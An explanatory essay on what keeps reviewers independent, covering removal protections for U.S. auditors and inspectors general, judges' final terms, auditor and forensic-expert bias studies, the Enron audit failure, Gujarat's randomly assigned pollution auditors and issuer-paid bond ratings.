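A fixed term protects a reviewer only if nobody can end it early. U.S. officials who check the federal government have had very different degrees of protection, and recent events have tested several of those protections.

The Comptroller General runs the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and serves a single fifteen-year term. The president nominates a candidate from a list that members of Congress propose, and the Senate confirms the nominee. Congress can remove the Comptroller General only by impeachment or by a joint resolution for one of a few listed causes, so a president who dislikes an audit cannot dismiss the auditor alone. The executive branch helps choose its auditor but cannot offer reappointment.

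Gene Dodaro reached the end of that term on 29 December 2025, amid a clash with the White House, according to Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025). Orice Williams Brown, whom Dodaro had designated, became acting head the next day. The law requires the outgoing head to designate someone from within the office, who serves until the Senate confirms a successor (GAO, *Comptroller General*). Brown was still acting head in the summer of 2026. *The changing of GAO's guard*, by the American ethics watchdog group CREW, reports that the two previous vacancies each lasted at least two years.

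The arrangement keeps the president from installing a temporary favourite. It can also leave a long gap between one head's long, secure term and the next. An acting head who wanted the permanent post would have the same reason to please the president as a reviewer seeking renewal.

Inspectors general have much weaker protection. They look for waste, fraud and misconduct inside federal departments, and the president can remove them. After President Trump removed two in 2020, Congress strengthened the rules in 2022, and a president must now notify Congress in advance and give reasons (The Washington Times, 2025). The notice period is 30 days. On 24 January 2025, days after returning to office, Trump fired 17 inspectors general without giving Congress advance notice or reasons.

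Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes concluded that Trump had broken the law, writing "That much is obvious", CBS News reported. But she refused to order their reinstatement. According to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025), she reasoned that losing 30 days of work was not "irreparable harm", which a court must find before issuing such an order. Trump could have dismissed them a month later anyway by following the procedure. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the lawsuit, *Storch v. Hegseth*, still listed the case as ongoing in August 2026.

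A rule that requires notice and reasons makes a dismissal more visible and may embarrass a president. In this case it did not keep any of the dismissed inspectors in office. The remaining inspectors general now know that a president can ignore the rule, and that a fired official who wins a ruling may still not get the job back.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court limited Congress's power to give officials stronger protection from removal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it held, six to three, that Congress could not restrict the president to firing members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for specified causes. The decision expressly overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld such limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the president must be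 able to remove officials who exercise his power, because otherwise they would not answer to him and, through him, to the people.

Roberts's reasoning resembles Sherman's position in 1787, with the president in place of the legislature, and it is weaker for officials whose job is to find fault. The FTC mainly reviews companies, so presidential control of its members does not by itself give those companies control over their reviewer. A company under investigation would gain indirect control if it could persuade the president to remove a commissioner. An inspector general investigates departments that the president runs, so the person who can dismiss the inspector general also heads the organisation under review.

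The ruling leaves some offices protected. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Roberts gave federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of institutions that do not necessarily exercise executive power. On the same day, in a separate case, the Court allowed Lisa Cook to remain on the Federal Reserve's board while she challenges her dismissal. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* also quotes Roberts as writing that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". That description fits GAO well, although the case did not concern it. Congress may therefore find it easier to protect a reviewer who works for Congress than one who works inside the executive branch.

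### Last terms and later jobs

Ellsworth objected to non-renewable terms on the grounds that an official with no hope of another term has less reason to do the job well. Judges in their final term offer a way to test this, but only if they did not choose to leave, since a judge who retires voluntarily may already have lost interest in the work. *Representation in State Supreme Courts* therefore uses mandatory retirement, which depends on age.

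Justices in such a final term were more likely to reverse death sentences, according to LSE's *State supreme court justices are more likely to reverse death penalty sentences* (2014). Final-term justices are also older, so part of the difference may come from age. But the result is consistent with the sentencing studies, in which judges became harsher when an election was near. People who think a death sentence should reflect public opinion will regard final-term justices as less accountable, while those who think only the law should matter may conclude that the earlier votes were the problem.

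Shepherd distinguishes accountability to voters from accountability to the governor. Scholars can defend an elected judge who follows public opinion as representing the voters. A judge who favours the governor's lawyers because the governor will decide on her reappointment is harder to defend, since the court is supposed to check the governor. Giving her a non-renewable term would remove her accountability to the governor, which the public had little reason to want.

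None of this rules out laziness, because votes alone can't reveal it. The Strasbourg evidence is mildly reassuring, since judges on non-renewable terms wrote more separate opinions. But Hermansen and Naurin offer some support for Ellsworth. At the EU's court, judges who had held many influential positions were more likely to win another term, but only when the court assigned those positions selectively. Hermansen and Naurin infer that governments were relying partly on the judgement of a judge's colleagues, and that judges might work harder as a result. They also warn that whoever hands out the influential positions inside the court gains power over the other judges.

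A non-renewable term does not remove the influence that worried Morris in 1787, the hope of a different job. A lawyer who joins the Strasbourg court at 45 will need new work at 54, and her own government is an obvious employer. Stiansen's conference paper points out that states can reward loyal judges with other prestigious offices. A draft resolution before the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly likewise warned that the nine-year term "may not have completely eliminated the leverage" that governments hold over judges. The fall in favouritism that Stiansen measured therefore shows how much the prospect of renewal mattered, and some of the favouritism that remained may have come from hopes of a later post.

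A job for life does not remove this incentive for judges who hope for promotion. Hermansen and Naurin cite research by Ryan Black and Ryan Owens (2016) on American federal appeals judges, who have permanent posts. Judges with a realistic chance of promotion to the Supreme Court voted more often in line with the president's preferences while a seat there was vacant, but other judges showed no such shift.

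## Why would an honest auditor go easy on the client who pays?

Like a judge who depends on a government to renew her term, an auditor depends on the company she audits to keep her on, and the company also pays her fee. Since the 1930s, US law has required publicly traded companies to have outside auditors examine their financial reports, but it lets each company hire and pay its own.

Accountants have long insisted that being paid by the client doesn't affect their work. In 2000 Gary Shamis, who chaired a committee of the American accountants' professional body, told the SEC: "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being." Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call such sentiments noble but not strong evidence of objectivity.

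An auditor might go easy on a client because she has worked out that she would lose more by issuing an adverse report than by staying silent. She might also do it because she sincerely believes that the accounts are better than they are. A rule that stops deliberate leniency may do nothing about this sincere misjudgment.

### What an auditor loses with a client

DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor independence, 'low balling,' and disclosure regulation*, explained what an auditor loses if a client leaves. The first year with a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn its business. A new auditor would face the same expense, so in later years the existing auditor can charge more than its own costs without losing the client. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent, and the auditor earns it every year for as long as it keeps the client.

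Firms bidding for a new client expect this surplus and compete for it by offering a first fee below cost, a practice known as low-balling. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a company pays its auditor $2.0m a year and that after the first year the audit costs $1.6m. The quasi-rent is $0.4m a year. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so at a discount rate of 10% ten years of it are worth:

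0.4/1.1 + 0.4/1.1² + … + 0.4/1.1¹⁰ = $2.46m

An auditor who expected to keep the client for those ten years could lose up to $2.46m on the first audit and still earn an ordinary return overall.

DeAngelo thought that auditors became beholden to their clients because of the surplus they expected from future audits, not because of low-balling, as regulators feared. The money lost on a discounted first audit is gone whether or not the auditor later reports a problem, so it shouldn't affect her decision. The future surplus can affect it, and would be at stake even if nobody offered discounts. But at least one later experiment, which Moore and colleagues cite, found that low-balling made auditors more willing to go along with a client, so the discount may have some effect of its own.

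Now suppose the auditor discovers that the company has inflated its profits. If she cares only about money, silence pays when:

chance of dismissal after an adverse report × quasi-rents at stake > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the company would dismiss her if she reported the problem. Reporting then has an expected cost of 0.70 × $2.46m, or $1.72m. If she keeps quiet, there is a 15% chance that somebody else uncovers the inflated profits, which would cost her firm $6m in damages and lost business. The expected cost of keeping quiet is therefore 0.15 × $6m, or $0.9m, which is about $0.8m less than the expected cost of reporting.

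If the chance of exposure rises to 50%, the expected cost of silence rises to $3.0m, and the auditor does better by reporting. The break-even chance is about 29%. She also does better by reporting if the company can't dismiss her, because reporting then costs her nothing and even a small risk of exposure is enough to make silence the worse choice. Reforms that take the choice of auditor from the client rely on this.

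The formula overstates the financial case for reporting because it ignores that dismissal comes soon and exposure may take years. If a fraud has a 50% chance of exposure and would take six years to come out, the $6m loss is worth only $3.39m today, the expected loss falls to $1.69m, and silence is again slightly more profitable. Moore and colleagues add that people who must choose between a certain loss and a gamble on a larger one tend to gamble. In 1995 Congress also reduced what an auditor could lose by staying silent. Courts had been able to make an auditor who was partly to blame for a fraud pay the investors' whole loss, and the new law generally limited the auditor's liability to its own share.

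The 70% is the least certain of these figures. Moore and colleagues cite research that found companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, but that does not establish how much more likely. They also concede that there is only indirect evidence that audit quality falls when clients hire and fire their auditors.

### Bias that the auditor cannot see

The formula assumes that the auditor knows the accounts are wrong. Moore and colleagues think intentional corruption is rare, and that most auditors who favour a client sincerely believe their own opinions.

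They start from the observation that people who want a particular answer notice the facts that support it and look harder for flaws in the facts that don't. Accounting leaves plenty of room for this because it requires estimates, such as the value of an asset that is rarely sold. The company makes the estimate, and the auditor only has to decide whether it is acceptable. People are more willing to accept someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. The chemical company's inspector might similarly accept the plant manager's claim that a brown stain on a valve was old paint.

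Small concessions can grow. Moore and colleagues describe an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass in one year. The next year the client goes slightly over the line, and objecting would mean admitting that she should have objected before. In the third year she approves a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it, and by the fourth she and the client are hiding what they did. She began with an honest misjudgement and is now making the kind of calculation DeAngelo described, except that reporting would expose her too, so she would have a reason to keep quiet even if the client could not dismiss her.

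Three of the same researchers later published experiments on that theory in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). They gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five short descriptions of difficult accounting problems. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half read that they worked for an outside investor considering buying a stake in it. The company's auditors approved its accounting 29% of the time and the investor's auditors 21%.

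The gap is modest, and the auditors' own valuations of the disputed items did not differ significantly between the two groups. But the conditions made bias unlikely. Nobody paid the auditors for their answers or asked them to justify an opinion to a client. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had closed after a scandal about its audits. One result counts against the 2006 theory. Having some auditors work out their own figure before judging the company's made no significant difference to how often they approved it, although it should have if merely ratifying a client's figure encourages bias.

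The other two experiments used paid volunteers, mostly young adults, in groups of four. One played the buyer of a company, one the seller, and each had an adviser. After advising their clients, the advisers privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was close to the estimate of a panel of professors, which was $14m. The bonus gave them a reason to drop their client's point of view, but sellers' advisers still put the value at $17.6m on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8m.

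The researchers varied how the advisers were paid. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of the client's gains, and some could hope for more work from the client afterwards. These differences had no significant effect on the advisers' private estimates, and advisers on a fixed fee were biased too. In the last experiment, every adviser received a fixed fee, and getting to know the client personally made no significant difference either. But each experiment had only 56 advisers, spread over six groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

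Calling this bias "unconscious" is slightly too strong, because the advisers tended to say, when asked, that their role had biased their estimates somewhat. But they badly underestimated by how much. In the first of these experiments, buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13m, when the estimates averaged $4.2m below the professors'. In the last one, 57% of advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5m of the professors', but only 25% of advisers were that close.

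These advisers' job was to take a side, while an auditor's job is to be neutral. Only the study of professional auditors tested people in that neutral position. Bias may be hard to overcome for advocates who have been arguing for a price, but it doesn't follow that a neutral reviewer acquires the same bias from being on a client's payroll.

### Forensic experts who thought they had a side

Better evidence on this comes from courts, where professionals with a duty of objectivity work for one side. Some American states can keep a sex offender confined after his sentence if a court finds him too dangerous to release. The prosecution and the defence often each hire a psychologist to assess him, and both psychologists may use the same scoring instruments. *An Empirical Test of the Adversarial Allegiance Effect When Evaluating Interrogation Coerciveness* (Short, 2024) reports that in 23 such trials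 in Texas, the prosecution's experts gave psychopathy scores that were on average about one standard deviation higher than those from the defence's experts (d = 1.03).

But lawyers choose their experts and might choose people who already lean their way. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) assigned experts to sides at random to separate this selection effect from any bias caused by being retained. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two common instruments in return for later scoring case files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 118 people from 15 states signed up and 108 came back three weeks later to do the scoring, for which the researchers paid $400.

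Each expert first spent 15 minutes with a lawyer who pretended to work for either a prosecution unit or a public defender. RSOL Wisconsin's *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe* (2013), which reposts an account by the forensic psychologist Karen Franklin, reports what he said. As a prosecutor, he said that the offenders his office brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. As a defender, he said that not every sex offender posed a high risk. In both roles he hinted at more work if things went well. The experts then all scored the same three real files, and some also scored a fourth, for an offender with very few psychopathic traits. Only four experts saw through the deception, and the researchers discarded their scores.

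On the 40-point Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. Short gives effect sizes of 0.55 to 0.85 for the significant differences. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial might, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large in fewer than 3%. The usual cutoff for psychopathy is 30, so a six-point difference can change how an expert describes a man to a jury.

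The gaps were smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99R, with effect sizes of 0.14 to 0.42. In their accounts of the study, Franklin says one of the four gaps was statistically significant and Short says none was. The effect was probably smaller because the Static-99R leaves less to the scorer's judgement. Its points are mostly for facts in an offender's record, such as his age and earlier convictions, while the PCL-R requires the scorer to judge whether he is glib or superficially charming. Palo Alto University's *What should forensic psychologists know about PCL-R training for field reliability challenges* gives the same explanation.

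A structured test is a limited remedy because someone still has to explain the score. According to Franklin's *Flawed science?* (2020), a collection of posts on this research, prosecution experts are far more likely than defence experts to compare a Static-99R score with the norms for high-risk offenders, which makes the same score look worse. An auditor who follows a detailed checklist would still have to choose what to emphasise in her opinion.

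Because the experts were assigned to sides at random, the experiment shows that being hired can change an expert's scores, but it doesn't show how. Some experts may have shaded their scores for money, since the lawyer hinted at future work, and Murrie and Boccaccini take no position on whether the cause was loyalty to a team, unconscious bias or greed. The experts' reactions afterwards fit unconscious bias better. Public employees thought that private practitioners would be the vulnerable ones, and experienced and inexperienced experts each blamed the other group. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, call this a "blind spot".

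Many experts also seem to have resisted favouring the side that hired them. In one case the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores from about 12 to 35 and the defence's from about 17 to 34, so the scores also depended heavily on which expert a side happened to get. The researchers looked for traits that might distinguish the experts who were swayed and found none, so nobody could have used the results to pick reliable experts in advance.

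Real cases probably involve more bias than the experiment did. Experts spend weeks, not 15 minutes, with the lawyers who hire them, and they choose whom to interview and which clients to accept. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. About 9% would take capital cases only for the defence, and they tended to oppose the death penalty more strongly than the others. None would work only for the prosecution. Bias from selection can therefore add to bias that develops after hiring, as selection and the hope of renewal added up among the Strasbourg judges.

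Not every study finds the effect. *A General Model of Cognitive Bias in Human Judgment*, a systematic review of research on forensic mental health, counted 17 studies that tested for biases of various kinds. Ten found significant effects, four found partial effects and three found none. In an experiment reported in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 psychologists and psychology students judged whether a child's allegation of abuse was credible. Their ratings did not depend on which side had supposedly hired them, but those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the child's account more than those working for the child's side.

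Unlike an expert in a trial, an auditor has no opposing team to beat, so she may feel less partisan. But the problem could also be worse in auditing, because no opposing expert contradicts her and investors usually see only one opinion.

### Would a large firm risk its name?

The worked example leaves out the auditor's other clients, a weakness DeAngelo pointed out in her other 1981 paper. An auditor with many clients has much more to lose than the fee from one of them. If the public learns that it covered up for one company, others may leave, and the auditor would lose their quasi-rents too. Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) builds a general theory on this idea and treats the spread of an auditor's income over many clients as the key private incentive for good work.

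Suppose exposure costs a firm a tenth of the quasi-rents from its other clients, at $2.46m per client, rather than a fixed $6m. A firm with five clients would lose about $1m if exposed. At a 15% chance of exposure, its expected loss is only $0.15m, so it would keep quiet to protect the $1.72m. A firm with 500 clients would lose about $123m, an expected loss of $18m, so it should report the problem. With these figures, reporting becomes the better financial choice at 48 clients.

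Well-known auditors look more independent to outsiders, but Moore and colleagues describe the research on firm size as inconclusive and cite two studies from the 1980s that found no effect.

Arthur Andersen is the hardest case for the argument that reputation keeps auditors honest. It was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, so its reputation should have been worth more to it than any single client. It audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits by about $650m. Another client, Waste Management, overstated its earnings by $1.43bn over five years, and US regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide the true figures. WorldCom, also a client, misstated its profits by $9bn. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies.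 The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

So Andersen stood to lose as much from exposure as the reputation argument could require, and it still signed the accounts. One explanation is that although the firm had a reputation to protect, the career of David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account, depended on Enron. Duncan was close enough to his client to draft a letter that Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent to the SEC defending Andersen's right to sell Enron consulting as well as audits. Staff also moved between the two companies.

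That can't be the whole explanation. Andersen's Professional Standards Group was responsible for holding the firm's auditors to the rules. Moore and colleagues report that people at the highest levels of the firm, who had its whole reputation to think about, overruled the group's recommendations on Enron.

Andersen's auditors may have thought exposure unlikely, or they may have convinced themselves that Enron's accounts were defensible. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) treat the case as calculated: Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron and looked away to avoid upsetting a valuable client. They offer it as a warning about assessors who depend on AI companies for money. Moore and colleagues suspect that a series of small concessions played at least some part. Both explanations lead to the same outcome, so we can't tell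 from the outcome which is right.

The reputation argument may also be weaker in general, because it assumes that clients want a strict auditor, whose approval is worth more to investors. That is true of a company with nothing to hide, but managers with something to hide would prefer an auditor known for being flexible, and managers have usually chosen the auditor. Enron kept Andersen after the Waste Management affair.

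One disaster is enough to show that auditors can fail even when they have a great deal to lose. It can't show that reputation usually fails to keep them honest, because we rarely hear about auditors who prevented a scandal by refusing to sign.

### Consulting fees

If money sways auditors, those who earn more from a client should be more lenient with it. By 1999 the major accounting firms made 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits from services other than auditing, such as installing computer systems and giving tax advice. Many sold these services to companies they also audited. Defenders argued that an auditor who advises a company understands its accounts better.

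The evidence conflicts on whether fees make auditors lenient. Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson found in 2002 that companies paying their auditors relatively more for non-audit services were more likely to narrowly meet earnings targets and made more use of accounting estimates that managers can adjust, which is a sign of leniency. The next year, Hollis Ashbaugh, Ryan LaFond and Brian Mayhew examined the same question with a measure that adjusted for each company's performance, and most of the effect disappeared. Moore and colleagues list three studies that suggest consulting fees bias auditors and six that dispute it, all from 2002 to 2004.

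In 2000 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, proposed barring auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. The plan failed, and the SEC required companies to disclose the fees instead. The Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, attributes the failure mainly to a lack of evidence that consulting compromised audits, while Moore and colleagues attribute it to lobbying. Both explanations can be true. Forty-six members of Congress called or wrote to Levitt, some of them threatening the SEC's budget, and he later called giving way his biggest mistake at the SEC. After Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from doing much of this work for audit clients, but it did not ban tax services.

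Accounting firms told the SEC that nobody could name a single audit that consulting had tainted. Moore and colleagues reply that this is like asking for proof that smoking caused one particular patient's cancer. If the bias is unconscious, there will be no incriminating memo. Their reply answers the demand for proof in single cases, but it doesn't explain why studies of many companies disagree, since those studies should detect unconscious bias too.

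The experiments suggest that merely working for a client may be enough to bias an auditor. Advisers in the 2010 study leaned towards their clients however they were paid, and the forensic experts did so after only a short meeting. If working for a client causes most of the bias, auditors with small consulting fees will be nearly as biased as those with large ones, and comparing the two will reveal little. A weak link between fees and leniency would then not be evidence in favour of letting companies choose their auditors. But this also makes the theory hard to refute with data on fees, since it is consistent with either a strong link or none. Testing it requires comparing auditors chosen by the client with auditors chosen by someone else.

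The accounting scholar Mark Nelson thought reform should wait for more data and that the profession deserved some trust in the meantime. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier. They disagreed partly about who should bear the burden of proof. The evidence on fees is split, so a reader who accepts Nelson's standard would leave the market alone, while one who thinks independence is the whole point of an outside audit would want the firms to prove that the arrangement is safe.

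### What disclosure and ethics codes can reach

Disclosing fees gives a calculating auditor a reason to be honest. If investors know how much she earns from a company, they can give her opinion less weight, and suspicious readers are more likely to discover what she left out. This raises the chance of exposure in the formula. But disclosure's record is unimpressive. The SEC first required companies to disclose consulting fees in 1978 and dropped the rule in 1982, after concluding that it was of too little use to investors.

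Disclosure does much less to correct a bias that the auditor can't see. Her readers learn that she has a conflict of interest, but not whether it changed her opinion or by how much. Moore and colleagues cite experiments in which people could not disregard advice even when they knew it was meant to manipulate them. Disclosure may even increase bias, since Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in 2005 that advisers can become more willing to give biased advice once the other person knows about the conflict, perhaps because they feel they have given fair warning.

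Codes of ethics have a similar gap. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* quotes the American accountants' code, which forbids members to "knowingly misrepresent facts". An auditor who finds a fraud has another reason not to hide it, since she would break that rule and could lose her licence, but an auditor who has persuaded herself that the figures are fair doesn't break it.

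Short tested something close to an ethics code. She had 38 people assess a police interrogation after reading material from the defence, and explained to some of them that an expert witness has a duty to be impartial. The explanation did not reduce their bias towards the defence. Her sample was small enough to miss a moderate benefit, but more elaborate methods have done no better. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants fill in a table that set each piece of evidence against each hypothesis, to draw their attention to rival explanations. This changed neither their ratings nor the evidence they stressed.

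Heavier penalties have the same problem, because an auditor who thinks she is objective has no reason to think they apply to her. But they can still influence her employer. A firm that fears ruin might pay colleagues who don't know the client to recheck her files, which could help as long as the firm's leaders can't overrule them the way Andersen's leaders overruled their own reviewers.

Unconscious bias also harms a review at an earlier stage than deliberate self-interest does. The auditor in the worked example has already found the inflated profits and is deciding whether to report them. An auditor who reads every doubtful figure in her client's favour never finds them, so protecting her from retaliation for reporting would not help.

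In laboratory studies of accountability, people reason more carefully and criticise their own views more when they must justify themselves to an expert whose opinion they can't guess. When they can guess it, they shift their views towards it. A company that hires an auditor almost always wants a clean report, and the auditor knows that before she starts the audit.

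## What happens when the client no longer chooses or pays the auditor?

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) knew of no market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor, so they created one for *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required annual environmental audits of plants with a high potential to pollute. Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm had to visit in three seasons, sample the waste water and chimney gases, and send the results to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

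To keep auditors honest, the court had barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to strike off firms that filed false reports. But before the experiment began, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, so many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The regulator gave most reports only a cursory look. Industry unsuccessfully asked the High Court to abolish the audit requirement because the regulator wasn't acting on the reports.

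Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the rules for some plants. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They picked 233 at random for a new system that ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
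- A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

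Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants that had hired their own auditors, and nobody warned those auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions under both systems.

Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in chimney gas, and that 73% were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that range. The colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had, which suggests that many auditors were inventing readings slightly below the limit, where they were safe, and not just adjusting real ones.

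Across all pollutants, 56% of the colleges' readings at these plants met the standard, but the auditors' reports put the share 29 percentage points higher. This implies that roughly two-thirds of the breaches were reported as compliance. Under the new system the gap shrank by 23 points, or about 80%, which implies that only about one breach in seven went unreported. These estimates are rough because a plant's emissions can change between visits. They also combine two steps in effective oversight, finding and reporting, because an auditor who takes no sample finds nothing.

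Most of the evidence suggests that the same firms reported more honestly under the new system, not just that the system attracted better auditors. Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, as did 15 of the 34 in the second. Reports from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants that had hired it directly. The researchers also compared each firm's readings with the colleges' own, a stricter test on a much smaller sample. The difference was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

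Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the comparison plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% reduction. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the result, and limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

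The share of readings that met the standard barely changed, and the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They responded to honest audits because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. When it found a plant slightly over a limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% when the reading was over ten times the limit.

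### Which part did the work?

The researchers introduced the parts of the new system together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could keep the extra money, or kick it back to the plant, and go on inventing readings. If they were checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency would still help them get hired. If they were randomly assigned but paid less than the cost of sampling, they still wouldn't take samples.

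Part of the improvement probably came from supervision rather than independence. Pollution readings in the reports from treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, while readings from the other plants did not. The researchers didn't randomise that step, so something else could have changed then. They also found signs that auditors hired directly by a plant reported more accurately if a college had recently checked their work there.

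The experiment is a limited test of Madison's remedy of having someone else appoint the reviewer. It ended the plant's hold over the auditor by no longer letting the plant choose or pay, but it also made the auditor answer to a new party that checked the work and, in the second year, paid for accuracy. Many of the false reports were also deliberate fabrications. The trial is therefore strong evidence that better incentives can stop auditors from lying, but weaker evidence about the sincere misjudgement that the forensic experts showed after 15 minutes with a lawyer.

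A parallel experiment suggests that more frequent inspection alone does less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report for one of the project's funders, describes how the researchers hired recently retired staff of the regulator to inspect some plants more often, roughly doubling inspections from two a year to four. The inspectors cited more violations, but in a preliminary analysis the plants did not cut their pollution significantly. The researchers thought this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

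Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the audit reform had a gross cost of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but they caution that these figures depend on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does. They also measured only two years. Over a longer period, the colleges might start colluding with the auditors they check.

Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now matches auditors with plants, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and each plant pays a fixed amount. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national Environment Audit Rules, and rule 13 also requires random assignment. But the rules leave fees to later guidelines and don't require anyone to repeat the auditors' readings. They also list audits assigned by a project's owner among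 an auditor's tasks. If that wording lets owners keep choosing auditors for some purposes, those auditors could still depend on the owners they audit.

### When borrowers began to pay for their own ratings

In an older case, only the payer changed. Rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. The main American agencies sold their ratings to investors until 1970, when Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Standard and Poor's (S&P) adopted this arrangement, known as issuer-pays, in July 1974.

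*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. An improvement in the economy or in the bonds should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why S&P caught up.

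S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. The increase lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which saved the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds whose issuers it had most reason to please. The journal version, *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (2012), identifies these as bonds with large expected fees or low credit quality, since weak borrowers gain most from a higher rating.

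*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same switches and suggests that higher ratings are not necessarily worse. An issuer may tell an agency it has hired things it would not tell an outside agency, so the hired agency could be giving higher ratings because it has learned good news. The evidence fits this account fairly well. Where issuer-paid agencies were more optimistic, the companies later earned higher profits, and these agencies also became better at predicting defaults than agencies that investors paid.

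Both effects could be present at once. Private information is a weaker explanation for why only certain bonds got higher ratings, though an agency may also work harder for a larger fee. As in the choice between a candid outsider and a dependent insider, payment by the issuer may give the agency better information but make it less willing to use it.

Later evidence from the rating agencies is less favorable to the issuer-pays model. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. They also cite Griffin and Tang, who found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. Disagreements between the two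 teams predicted later downgrades.

Charging investors instead of issuers doesn't make a rating agency neutral either. In an experiment described in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), participants' ratings tended to favour their investor clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the result. Although ratings are supposed to inform investors, one who already holds a bond may want a flattering grade as much as the issuer does.

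### What happens when clients can easily go elsewhere

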